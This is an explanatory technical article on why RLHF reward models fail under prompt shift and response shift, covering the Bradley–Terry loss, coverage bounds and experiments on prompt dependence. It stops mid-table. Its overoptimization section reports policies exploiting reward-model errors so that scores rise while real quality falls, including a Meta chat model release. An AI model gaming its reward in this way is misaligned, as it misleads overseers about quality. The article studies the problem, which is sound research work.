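# Prompt shift and response shift as causes of reward model failure

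## What a reward model learns and how its inputs change in use

A reward model is a machine-learning model, usually an adapted language model, that gives a numerical score to a response to a prompt. Developers use it as a stand-in for human judgement because training a chatbot by trial and error can take millions of sample responses, far more than people could grade. People can compare tens of thousands of responses, and a reward model trained on those comparisons can score the rest. The technique is part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to turn its GPT-3 language model into the instruction-following InstructGPT models of 2022.

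The score depends on the prompt and the response, and either can change after training. New users ask about things that the training prompts did not cover. A newer language model, or the same one after further training, writes responses unlike the ones that people compared. Both changes can make the scores less reliable, though perhaps not equally.

### Where preference pairs come from

A reward model's training data starts with a set of prompts. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) took most of InstructGPT's prompts from customers who were trying out earlier versions of the models, and had labelers write the rest. The reward model's training data included about 33,000 prompts. Open-ended writing made up 45.6% of the customers' prompts, open questions 12.4%, and requests to extract something from a text 1.9%. Over 96% of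 the data was in English. A reward model trained on this data has learned from few examples of extraction or of languages other than English.

Next, a model or person, called the generator, writes responses to the prompts. For InstructGPT, the generator was mostly GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning, which trained it to imitate answers that labelers had written. Contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to the same prompt and a label marking the better one.

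Comparisons are easier to collect than example answers. Sun and van der Schaar (2025) note in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* that users and annotators are often better at choosing between two responses than at writing one. A stronger model can also replace the annotators. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) could not afford to buy enough measurements from people, so they had a large "gold" reward model label 100,000 pairs. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to label 300,000 pairs.

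The choice of response pairs limits what a reward model can learn. According to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), if all the rejected responses are obviously bad, the model may learn coarse preferences about format or refusals and nothing subtle about truthfulness. Both responses in a pair normally answer the same prompt, but *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) found that reward models did better when trained on comparisons between responses to different prompts. The gain was largest where the responses to each prompt were similar.

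### The training loss and accuracy

Ouyang and colleagues built the reward model from a fine-tuned language model. They removed the last layer, which turns the network's internal state into predictions of the next word, and had the network output a single number. This number, r(x, y), is the score of response y to prompt x. Training adjusts the network until the preferred response y⁺ in each pair tends to score higher than the rejected response y⁻.

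The usual loss function comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It sets the probability that a labeler prefers y⁺ at σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss on a pair is the negative logarithm of that probability:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

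The difference inside the brackets is the margin, the preferred response's score minus the other response's score. *OR Else* (2026), which describes a small reward model of this type, notes that when the two scores are equal, the probability is one half and the loss is log 2, or about 0.693. At a margin of 2, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. At a margin of −2, where the wrong response scores higher, the loss is 2.13. Training a reward model is in effect logistic regression on differences between scores.

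The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score leaves the loss unchanged. The zero point of the scale is therefore arbitrary, and a score of 3 has no meaning by itself. Before reinforcement learning, Ouyang and colleagues shifted all scores so that the answers written by labelers averaged zero.

Accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which the reward model scores the preferred response higher. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) counts a tie as half. Suppose the preferred response leads by 2.0, 1.1 and 0.3 on three pairs, ties on a fourth, and trails by 0.4 on a fifth. The reward model gets full credit for three pairs and half credit for the tie, so its accuracy is 3.5/5, or 70%. The lead of 0.3 counts as much as the lead of 2.0. Calibration, a separate property, concerns whether larger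 margins go with a better chance of being right.

Guessing gives 50% accuracy, and real reward models often score closer to that than to 100%, partly because people disagree. The InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and reward models trained on their labels predicted the preferences of labelers from the same group with 72.4% accuracy. Accuracy was 69.6% on labelers whose judgements were not in the training data. That small drop came from a change of labelers, which is a separate source of error from changes in prompts or responses.

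### Which input moves in each use

Developers use a trained reward model in two main ways. The simpler is best-of-N selection, in which a generator writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) used this procedure to compare reward models trained on the same number of labels. A 7-billion-parameter language model wrote eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, each reward model selected one response per prompt, and two larger reward models judged the selected responses.

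Best-of-N selection does not change the generator. If the generator also wrote the responses in the training pairs, the candidates resemble those responses and only the prompts change, as new users arrive with new tasks. Replacing the generator with a newer one changes the candidates too, even if users keep asking the same things. Even when the candidates are ordinary, the winning response is an unusual sample. Gao and colleagues express its distance from the generator's normal output as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For best-of-N, this equals log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 1.2 for N = 8 and about 10 for N = 60,000, the largest N they tried.

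The other use is reinforcement learning, which trains the generator itself, usually called the policy. The policy answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more probable. Ouyang and colleagues ran this loop on 31,000 prompts from the same customer interface that had supplied most of the reward model's prompts, so the prompts stayed similar to those in its training data. The responses moved away from that data, because most of the training pairs came from the policy's supervised predecessors and every update changed the policy. Ouyang and colleagues added a penalty on KL divergence to keep the policy near its starting point, which slows this drift but does not stop it.

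OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) had noted three years earlier that if the trained policy ends up very different from its starting model, the reward model "will suffer a large distributional shift". The researchers therefore kept collecting labels during training, on responses from the current policy, and retrained the reward model 19 times. Fresh labels mattered for summarization but not for simpler tasks of writing in a given style, so the harm from response shift seems to depend on the task.

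In a conversation, the prompt and the response are harder to separate, because the prompt for the tenth reply contains the nine replies before it, which a new chat model will also have written. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this sort at Meta, where users of Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger chat with AI characters. Its reward models take in the character's instructions and the whole conversation. One of them, trained on data up to September 2024, was 72.5% accurate on the September batch of preference pairs, but only 55.8% to 57.5% accurate on the October, November and December batches. On pairs that annotators had labelled while chatting live with a character, accuracy fell from 60.8% to between 50.0% and 51.3%, about the same as guessing.

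Meta kept its annotation guidelines nearly constant over those months, so a change in what annotators were looking for is unlikely to explain much of the loss. But users' conversations and the deployed chat model were both changing. The figures show that a reward model can become outdated within weeks, but not how much of the loss each change caused.

### Overoptimization

Overoptimization occurs when a policy's score keeps rising while the true quality of its responses stalls or falls. Gao and colleagues measured it by training small "proxy" reward models on the gold model's labels, optimizing against a proxy, and checking the results with the gold model. For best-of-N selection, the gold score followed the curve d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The curve rises until d = α/(2β) and then falls. Gao and colleagues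 show that if the proxy's errors were well-behaved noise, independent of the true quality, a higher proxy score would always mean a higher gold score on average, though the gold score would rise by less. Since the gold score did eventually fall, either the noise was not well-behaved or some errors were not noise. Errors on unfamiliar responses are an obvious candidate, because optimization moves the policy towards such responses. Errors on unfamiliar prompts exist before the first update. If the list of prompts is fixed, optimization cannot add more unfamiliar prompts, but it can make the existing errors worse.

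Meta encountered this problem in a live product. The reward model trained on user traffic scored the twelfth version of the chat model above its predecessor on 70.7% of prompts, compared with 50% to 65% for earlier successful versions. A second reward model, trained on internal traffic, scored the new version higher on only 43.7%. In a week-long test with real users, breadth of engagement rose by just 0.05% and depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed the policy into regions where the reward model was unreliable, and they have since treated a win rate above 65% as a warning. The evidence comes from a single release, and the diagnosis was made afterwards. Engagement is also a narrow measure of quality, though it was what Meta was trying to raise.

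### What to buy with a labelling budget

Knowing whether a change of prompts or a change of responses does more damage to a reward model's judgements, and why, would help a developer decide which preference pairs to pay for. Labels are slow to collect, though not very expensive. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of open reward models, each human label cost between $0.10 and $0.70, and fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week. At those rates, 10,000 pairs would cost $1,000 to $7,000 and take three to five weeks.

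Adding more data of the same kind improves a reward model only slightly. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), doubling the training data raised accuracy by about 1.1%. *Skywork-Reward-V2* found almost no gain from 12 million additional uncurated pairs. Reusing old labels doesn't help either. Gao and colleagues saw no change in the gold score when they trained on the same data four times, but a substantial improvement from four times as much new data.

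A developer who thinks that prompts are the weak point would collect a wider range of them and answer them with any available generator. One who worries about responses would keep the old prompts, answer them again with the new generator or the current policy, and pay for labels on the results. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (2024) also treats responses as the problem, but tries to avoid the cost of labelling by retraining the reward model on the policy's responses without new human labels. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) recommends labelling pairs with small predicted margins and spending more of the budget in the early rounds of training. This advice applies whether the new pairs vary the prompts or the responses.

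In a recent experiment, Aouad and colleagues increased the number of preference comparisons from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, with 300 pairs for each, and recorded the best gold score that best-of-N selection could reach. The gain grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which rises from about 2.5 to about 3.6 over that five-hundredfold increase. A single generator wrote every response in both training and testing, so the experiment did not measure how well the same labels would work on a second generator's responses.

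## Defining prompt shift and response shift

Every input to a reward model consists of a prompt x and a response y. The probability of meeting a particular combination is the product of two factors:

D(x, y) = p(x) μ(y | x)

p(x) is the probability that a user sends prompt x, and μ(y | x) is the probability that the generator responds to x with y. Both responses in a preference pair come from μ for the same x. When several generators produced the training responses, μ is a mixture of their distributions, weighted by the share of responses each produced.

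Prompt shift is a change from p to another distribution p′ while μ stays the same. Response shift is a change from μ to μ′ while p stays the same. For example, prompt shift occurs when a chatbot that mostly wrote marketing copy becomes popular with law students. Response shift occurs when the marketing customers stay and the developer replaces the chatbot with a newer one. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto et al., 2024) uses the two terms in much the same way, and separates test sets that change one factor from those that change both.

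Response shift is a change in the answers that a given prompt receives. A change in the overall pool of responses is not necessarily response shift, because prompt shift alone can change that pool a good deal when different questions get different answers.

### Changes in the labelling rule

Accuracy also depends on the labels. We write q(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) for the probability that annotators prefer y₁ to y₂ as an answer to x. New annotators or new guidelines change q even if every prompt and response stays the same. Such a change caused the InstructGPT reward models' small loss of accuracy on unfamiliar labelers.

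Suppose a reward model agrees with 80% of the labels on a test set. The developer then revises the labeling guidelines in a way that reverses 10% of the labels, regardless of whether the reward model agreed with them. Agreement falls to 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74%, although the reward model gives the same scores as before.

The remedy also differs. Under prompt shift or response shift, the old labels are still correct, but too few of them cover the new inputs. When the labeling rule changes, some of the old labels become wrong and annotators have to redo them. Prompt shift and response shift are both cases of what statisticians call covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the rule stays the same.

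New prompts can make a rule seem to have changed when it has not. Annotators who see requests for medical advice for the first time may apply a standard that the guidelines never mentioned. If they would have applied the same standard a year earlier, q has not changed, and the new prompts only involve a part of it that had not been tested before.

### The coverage bound

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, derive an upper limit on the harm that the two shifts can do together. They assume a true reward, which gives each response the score between 0 and 1 that it deserves. The true reward stays fixed when the inputs change, so the bound does not cover changes in the labelling rule. The error on a response is the reward model's score minus the true one, and the bound is

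|E_new[error]| ≤ C × √(E_train[error²])

The left side is the size of the average error over the prompts and responses that the reward model scores in use. The square root on the right is the typical size of its errors on the training distribution. The coverage coefficient, C, is the largest factor by which the shift can amplify those errors.

Let w be the ratio of an input's probability in use to its probability in training, p′(x)μ′(y | x) / (p(x)μ(y | x)). An input with w = 5 is five times as common in use as in training. C is the square root of the average of w² over the training distribution. Without any shift, w is 1 for every input, so C is 1. Inputs that are rare in training but common in use have a large w, and squaring w makes them account for most of the average.

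Weighting each training input by w reproduces the new distribution, so the average error in use equals the training average of w × error. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits the average of a product, then gives the bound.

Since w is a prompt ratio times a response ratio, Tang and colleagues can split the coefficient:

C ≤ C_prompt × C_pol

C_prompt = √(E_p[(p′(x)/p(x))²])

C_pol = max over x of √(E_μ[(μ′(y | x)/μ(y | x))²])

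C_prompt measures how far the prompts have moved, averaged over the training prompts. C_pol measures how far the policy has moved from the generators that wrote the training responses, at the prompt where it has moved furthest. C_pol can therefore be large even if the policy has changed its answers to only one rare prompt.

The bound is hard to use directly. If the new generator produces a kind of response that never occurred in training, w is infinite and the bound puts no limit on the error. Developers also cannot calculate the training error, because preference labels show which response is better, not what score each deserves. A large error also does not always mean bad rankings. A reward model that scores every response to some prompt 0.3 too high has a large error on that prompt but still ranks the responses correctly.

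The bound suggests that new preference data can help by reducing the training error or by coming from closer to the policy's current output, which reduces C. Tang and colleagues do not work out how many labels to buy for either purpose.

### Equally large shifts with unequal costs

Suppose a reward model picks the wrong response in 20% of ordinary pairs. The error rate is 20 points higher if both responses are in an unfamiliar style, and 2 points higher if the prompt is of an unfamiliar type. Pairs with unfamiliar response styles and pairs with unfamiliar prompt types each make up 10% of the training data, and the two conditions occur independently.

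| Prompt type | Style of both responses | Error rate | Share in training | Share after prompt shift | Share after response shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Familiar | 20% | 81% | 9% | 9% |
| Unfamiliar | Familiar | 22% | 9% | 81% | 1% |
| Familiar | Unfamiliar | 40% | 9% | 1% | 81% |
| Unfamiliar | Unfamiliar | 42% | 1% | 9% | 9% |
| **Average error** | | | **22.2%** | **23.8%** | **38.2%** |

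Raising the share of unfamiliar prompts in the data from 10% to 90% lowers accuracy by 1.6 points, while the same increase in the share of the unfamiliar style lowers it by 16 points.

However, the two shifts are equally large by the measure in the bound, so the bound can't rank them. In both, the unfamiliar kind becomes nine times as common and the familiar kind one-ninth as common, which makes the coefficient √(0.1 × 9² + 0.9 × (1/9)²), or about 2.85. The bound is also very loose here. If "error" is defined as 1 for a wrong choice and 0 for a right one, the same proof only limits the share of wrong choices to 2.85 × √0.222, or 134%.

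Which shift does more harm depends on where the reward model makes its mistakes. If unfamiliar prompts added 20 points and unfamiliar styles added 2, prompt shift would do more harm, even with the same coefficients and training error. Comparing the two shifts therefore requires evidence about how reward models err, as well as how far the prompts and responses have moved.

### Cases that are hard to classify

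Harder questions often get longer answers. Suppose a generator writes about 100 words in reply to an easy question and 500 in reply to a hard one. If hard questions rise from 10% to 50% of the traffic, the average answer grows from 140 words to 300. This is prompt shift, because the generator still answers each question as it did before. But if the reward model fails, the cause may be the longer answers rather than the harder questions.

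Suppose that, in the example above, all the unfamiliar prompts, and no others, get responses in the unfamiliar style. The training error is still 22.2%, but raising the share of these prompts to 90% now increases the error to 20 + 0.9 × 22 = 39.8%. The same prompt shift added 1.6 points when prompts and styles were independent. It now adds 17.6, mostly because the responses change too. To find this out, a developer would have to collect labels on short answers to hard questions and long answers to easy ones.

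Conversations are awkward for a different reason, since the chat model's earlier replies become part of the prompt. Replacing the chat model changes only μ for the first reply, but it changes both μ and p for later replies. Meta's reward models could therefore have received new prompts even if users had kept saying the same things.

Research on training chat models has dealt with the same problem. *Regressing the Relative Future* (2024) warns that a policy trained on conversation histories written by its starting model may do badly in live conversation, so its method has the current policy generate new conversations in each round. According to the formal analysis in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026), a policy's deviations from recorded conversations compound over the turns. A simulated user can supply fresh conversations, but its own errors accumulate quadratically.

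*Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) measured this drift in software-engineering agents, which choose each action after reading everything they have done so far. Over the course of a task, the student model's histories moved further from those of the expert it had learned to imitate. All of this work concerns policies, but a reward model that reads the same histories would be subject to the same drift.

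An experimenter can still separate the two factors. If an old and a new chat model reply to the same recorded histories, only μ changes. To change only p, the experimenter can have one of the models reply to histories recorded with each model.

A change to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer puts before the user's message, can be prompt shift or response shift, depending on whether the reward model receives the system prompt. Suppose a developer adds an instruction to answer in one short paragraph. If the reward model receives the system prompt, the instruction is part of x and adding it is prompt shift, although users notice a new style of answer. If the reward model receives the user's message without the system prompt, x stays the same and the answers change, so the same edit is response shift. In that case, the labelling rule may also seem to change, because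 annotators who know about the instruction will mark down long answers, but the reward model's input doesn't include the instruction.

### Why tests across public datasets mix the changes

Researchers often train a reward model on one public preference dataset and test it on another. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) did this in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, using three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. They were studying weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels. In one set of runs, they trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama reward model on half of a dataset's training pairs, then used it to label the other half for an 8-billion-parameter student.

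The student trained on HelpSteer3 was 75.7% accurate on new pairs from that dataset, 68.7% on UltraFeedback, and 54.4% on Anthropic Helpful. Le and colleagues also trained 8-billion-parameter models on each dataset's original labels, and these lost accuracy on other datasets too, so weak labels were not the main cause. The lengths in the table are averages in tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes.

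| Test dataset | Prompt length | Preferred response length | Source of labels | Accuracy after training on HelpSteer3 | Accuracy after training on the test dataset's own training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 565 | 389 | Graded preferences from several annotators | 79.3% | 79.3% |
| UltraFeedback | 182 | 275 | GPT-4 ratings on several criteria | 73.5% | 77.3% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 162 | 56 | People's choices between two responses | 61.0% | 72.6% |

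On average across all transfers between datasets, a model trained on another dataset's original labels scored 5.22 points lower than one trained on the target dataset. Ordinary training on weak labels widened that gap by only 1.15 points.

Nobody can tell how much of the 5.22 points is due to prompts and how much to responses. The average prompt is 71% shorter in Anthropic Helpful than in HelpSteer3, and the average preferred response is 86% shorter. The two datasets also collected labels differently. The harmlessness datasets use different criteria, since PKU-SafeRLHF records which of two responses is safer and RAIL combines several standards of responsible AI. Le and colleagues acknowledge that prompts, response styles and labelling policies vary together in their tests.

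The test sets also seem to differ in difficulty. A Llama model trained on RAIL's original labels was 91.1% accurate on RAIL and 96.5% on PKU-SafeRLHF, while a model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF was only 89.3% accurate on PKU-SafeRLHF. Easier pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF could explain why the RAIL model scored higher there than on RAIL, but not why it beat the model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF. Raw accuracy on a second dataset is therefore a poor measure of how much a shift harms a model's performance.

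A cleaner test would have several generators answer a common set of prompts and one group of annotators label all the responses. The experimenter could then change the prompts or the generator and hold everything else constant.

### What an equal-sized change would mean

Even in a clean experiment, researchers have to decide how far to shift the prompts and the responses. If the new prompts differ only slightly from the training data and the new responses differ greatly, any reward model will look robust to prompt shift.

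An experimenter could match the coverage coefficients of a prompt shift and a response shift. For best-of-N selection, *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) shows that the chi-squared divergence, which equals C² − 1, is at most (N − 1)²/(2N − 1). The coefficient for N = 16 is therefore at most 2.87. By this measure, choosing the best of 16 responses can be about as large a change as raising a type of prompt from 10% to 90% of the data, which has a coefficient of 2.85.

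*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that there is no limit to how far the KL formula that Gao and colleagues used for best-of-N can be from the true divergence. For example, if a generator always gives the same answer, choosing among 16 copies of it changes nothing, so the true divergence is zero, but the formula gives 1.8.

A developer can calculate the response ratios for a policy trained by reinforcement learning, because a language model assigns a probability to any text. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses these ratios to retrain the reward model as the policy changes, giving more weight to training responses that the current policy is likely to write. The method did significantly better than its baselines on summarization and chatbot tasks. It requires the probability of every training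 response under the model that wrote it, which developers often lack for data from mixed sources. The problem is worse for prompts, because no one knows the probability that a user will type a particular question.

Response ratios also multiply across the tokens of a text. If a policy's change at each token raises the average squared ratio by a factor of 1.05, the factor over 200 tokens is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000, and C is about 130. A slight change in wording would then count as a very large shift, though it might hardly affect the reward model's judgements.

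Measuring shift as a distance between embeddings doesn't require probabilities. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and the Fréchet distance compares the mean and spread of two sets of these lists. The study of software agents used it to measure drift in the agents' histories. It works for prompts as easily as for responses, but a distance of 10 between two sets of prompts may not mean the same as a distance of 10 between two sets of responses. The embeddings may also miss features that affect the reward model's scores.

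In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) also translated prompts and responses separately. They then tried a more direct method, randomly inserting, deleting or replacing words with the same range of probabilities for prompts and responses. Equal rates of editing may not have equal effects, however. The responses were summaries, and garbling one word in five may destroy more of the meaning of a summary than of the longer text it summarizes. LeVine and colleagues caution that random edits do not represent any real-world shift, and that the original preference labels may no longer hold after heavy editing.

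A developer may care less about comparing prompt and response shifts of equal size than about comparing the changes a product actually goes through, such as six months of new users and one new version of the model. That comparison would show which preference pairs to buy next. The result might not apply to another product, where the users might change faster or the model less often.

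## Why pairwise training may make a reward model less sensitive to prompts

New responses should arguably do more harm than new prompts, even if the two changes are equally large. Both responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt, so subtracting one score from the other removes any part of the score that depends on the prompt alone, including any error in that part. Only errors that differ between the two responses can change which one scores higher.

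### The cancellation argument

The argument is easier to check if the score is a sum of three terms:

r(x, y) = c(x) + s(y) + m(x, y)

The prompt term, c(x), depends only on the prompt. For instance, a reward model might give lower scores to all answers to legal questions. The response term, s(y), depends only on the response, and might reflect its fluency or length. The match term, m(x, y), depends on both, and includes whether this response answers this prompt. The margin between two responses is then

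r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = [s(y₁) − s(y₂)] + [m(x, y₁) − m(x, y₂)]

The prompt term has cancelled.

Suppose the preferred response scores 2.0 and the other scores 1.2. The margin is 0.8, which gives a preference probability of 0.69. If an unfamiliar prompt lowers both scores by 5, to −3.0 and −3.8, the margin and the probability stay the same. If an unfamiliar style lowers only the preferred response's score by 1, the margin becomes −0.2, the probability falls to 0.45, and the reward model ranks the wrong response higher.

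*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) proves the general result that adding any function of the prompt, c(x), to a reward model's scores doesn't change the Bradley–Terry loss, the accuracy or the ranking of responses to each prompt. Each prompt's zero point is therefore arbitrary, and pairwise training does nothing to correct c(x). By contrast, the loss for a reward model trained to predict numerical ratings penalizes scores that are too high or too low for a whole prompt.

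### Which errors cancel

Errors in scoring responses also cancel when they change both scores equally. If a new generator writes every answer in bullet points and the reward model scores bullet points one point too high, both responses gain a point and the margin stays the same. An error on only one response affects accuracy only if it is larger than the margin. If the other response scores 1.2, lowering the preferred response from 2.0 to 1.5 still leaves it ahead, although the predicted probability that it is preferred falls from 0.69 to 0.57.

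Prompt shift can also do harm through errors outside c(x). Errors in s(y) can grow if the same generator gives longer or otherwise unfamiliar answers to the new prompts. New prompts can also cause errors in m(x, y). For example, a reward model trained on few legal questions may misjudge which of two answers addresses the point of law.

By this argument, prompt shift will do little damage only if margins depend mainly on s(y) and the answers to the new prompts resemble the answers to the old ones. Cancellation alone does not guarantee either condition.

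### Why training may favour the response term

*Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) explains why a reward model might come to rely on s(y). There are far more possible responses than any dataset can contain, so a given pair usually appears with only one prompt. To learn that y₁ is better than y₂ for one prompt and worse for another, a reward model would ideally be trained on the same pair labelled under both. Without such examples, the training loss can fall even if the scores don't depend on the prompt at all.

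Response features can also predict the labels quite well. *RRM* (2024) gives the example of a dataset in which the longer response wins 80% of the time. A reward model could reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens, and it would keep that accuracy on completely new prompts as long as the longer response still won 80% of the time.

Mao and colleagues looked for this behaviour in QRM-Llama3-8B, a published reward model. They took response pairs from two of its training datasets, replaced each prompt with others from the same dataset, and recalculated the margins. The new margins were centred on the original values.

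They then calculated how much of a margin does not depend on the prompt, which they call the prompt-free part of the reward. Suppose two responses could equally well have been written for any of three prompts, and their margins under those prompts are 2, 1 and 0. Subtracting 1 from each leaves margins of 1, 0 and −1, which give preference probabilities of 0.73, 0.50 and 0.27. These average one half, so the remaining margins favour neither response, and the prompt-free margin is 1. In practice, a computer search finds the number to subtract, and the average gives more weight to prompts that the generator would have been more likely to answer with these two responses.

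In the notation above, the prompt-free margin is roughly s(y₁) − s(y₂). This is only approximate because the division between s and m is partly a convention. We could move a function of the response from s(y) to m(x, y) without changing any score. Mao and colleagues fix the division by requiring the prompt-related part to favour neither response on average.

Mao and colleagues also used the prompt-free margin to choose training data. At each step, they trained the reward model on pairs with small or negative prompt-free margins and returned pairs with large margins to the pool for later. They reasoned that if a response already wins easily whatever the prompt, more training on that pair mostly strengthens the existing bias. They report that this method beat strong baselines on standard evaluations, which suggests that ordinary training relies on s(y) more than it should.

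### Scoring responses under the wrong prompt

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested the match term more directly, using prompts and responses from HelpSteer2, a dataset that people had rated for helpfulness. They scored each response under its own prompt and under four others chosen at random. If the scores didn't depend on the prompt, a response would score highest under its own prompt about 20% of the time. They also scored each response under three related prompts that asked for something else. The table shows the drops in score, measured in standard deviations of the reward model's ordinary scores.

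| Reward model | Main training signal | Own prompt scores highest of five | Drop under a random prompt | Drop under a related prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Pairs | 99% | 3.16 | 2.16 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Pairs | 98% | 3.60 | 2.55 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | Pairs | 88% | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | Ratings | 99% | 3.65 | 1.90 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | Ratings | 99% | 3.25 | 2.16 |
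| DPA-Mistral-7B | Ratings | 94% | 3.37 | 1.77 |

These reward models do not ignore the prompt. In a statistical breakdown of the scores, matching a response with its own prompt had 4 to 18 times the effect of which response was scored. The prompt term, c(x), can't explain the result for random prompts. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced every response with the same stock reply, the original prompt won only 19% to 21% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. But for two of the six models, the original prompt still beat the related prompts more often than chance, so c(x) accounts for part of those drops.

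The scores depended on the task much more than on its wording. Differences in wording among three paraphrases of each prompt accounted for only 1% to 5% of the total variance in the scores. A prompt shift that consists mostly of new phrasing may therefore do little harm.

The small change in margins in Mao and colleagues' test is compatible with the large fall in scores in this one, because an unrelated prompt usually makes both responses irrelevant. If the scores of 2.0 and 1.2 fall to −1.0 and −1.8, each response has lost three points and the margin is still 0.8. The match term is large, but most of it is common to the two responses, and that part cancels just as c(x) does.

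This also makes the result for QRM-Llama3-8B weaker evidence against the model. If neither response answers the new prompt, there may be no correct preference between them, so a margin of 0.8 is hard to call an error. Mao and colleagues regard the substituted prompts as meaningful queries, which is most convincing when both responses could plausibly answer the new prompt. That rarely happens when prompts are chosen at random.

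Modrzejewski and Radzikowski warn that their proof does not predict how far a score will fall under the wrong prompt. The table supports this, since scores from two of the three models trained on pairs fell about as much as scores from the models trained on ratings, while scores from the third, Tulu, fell much less. The models also differ in their data and base models, so the table can't isolate the effect of pairwise training.

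*Poolwise* provides a more controlled comparison. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained several 1.7-billion-parameter models on the same HelpSteer2 pairs with different losses. Random prompts lowered scores by about 2.0 standard deviations for the models trained with a Bradley–Terry loss and by about 2.8 for those trained to predict ratings. Pairwise training therefore seems to have weakened the dependence on prompts.

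The cancellation may matter less than the labels, which record only which response won and not by how much. Another group of models learned to predict 1 for every preferred response and 0 for every rejected one. Their loss penalizes errors in c(x), so the prompt term doesn't cancel, but their scores fell by only 1.95 standard deviations. When the pairwise loss accounted for how far apart the ratings were, the drop rose to 2.60, though the results varied a good deal between training runs.

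### Changing only a demographic detail

Random prompts are a crude test, since real users rarely receive answers to someone else's question. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested a much smaller change, using pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a person was black or white, or female or male. The researchers kept pairs where this difference should not affect the answer, such as requests for cooking instructions. A small language model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scored each response under both versions of the prompt. The researchers used only responses that contained no demographic words to swap, so the response text was identical under both versions.

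On average, the same response scored 0.243 higher under the white prompt than under the black one, and 0.236 higher under the male prompt than under the female one. The white version scored higher in 69.0% of the comparisons by race, and the male version in 73.8% of those by gender.

The size of the difference depended on which prompt the response was written for. Responses written for the white prompt scored 0.331 higher under that prompt, while those written for the black prompt scored 0.153 higher under theirs. For gender, the differences were 0.379 for responses to the male prompt and 0.088 for responses to the female prompt.

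Demir and colleagues divide the effect into two parts. The average of the two figures, about 0.24 for both race and gender, is a constant preference for white and male prompts. Like c(x), it cancels when the reward model compares responses to the same prompt. Half the difference between the figures, about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender, is a bonus that a response receives under the prompt it was written for. This bonus is part of m(x, y) and does not cancel.

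The effect on a single comparison is small. If an average response written for the white prompt ties with one written for the black prompt when both are scored under the black prompt, it leads by 0.331 − 0.153, or about 0.18, under the white prompt. That lead gives it a preference probability of 0.54, and the equivalent for gender is 0.57. Switching the prompt would therefore change few verdicts unless the responses' scores were already close.

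Reinforcement learning can amplify such a bonus, so an error in the match term that hardly affects accuracy can still shape what a policy learns. Demir and colleagues trained a policy with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that compares each response's score with those of other responses to the same prompt. This comparison removes the constant preference but still rewards the policy for tailoring answers to the group that the prompt names. Responses written for the two groups were scored under the same prompt, with any demographic words swapped to match. Their score distributions were almost the same before training and had moved apart afterwards.

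### Removing the question

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested how often reward models for mathematics chose a correct solution in best-of-N selection with the original question, with no question, and with a different problem's question. Their Skywork models and one of their Llama models are process reward models, which score each step of a solution. The other Llama model scores only the whole solution. The table shows the average percentage of problems solved across four benchmarks, with the Skywork models choosing from 16 solutions per problem and the Llama models from 8.

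| Reward model | No reward model | Correct question | No question | Wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Skywork, 7 billion parameters | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
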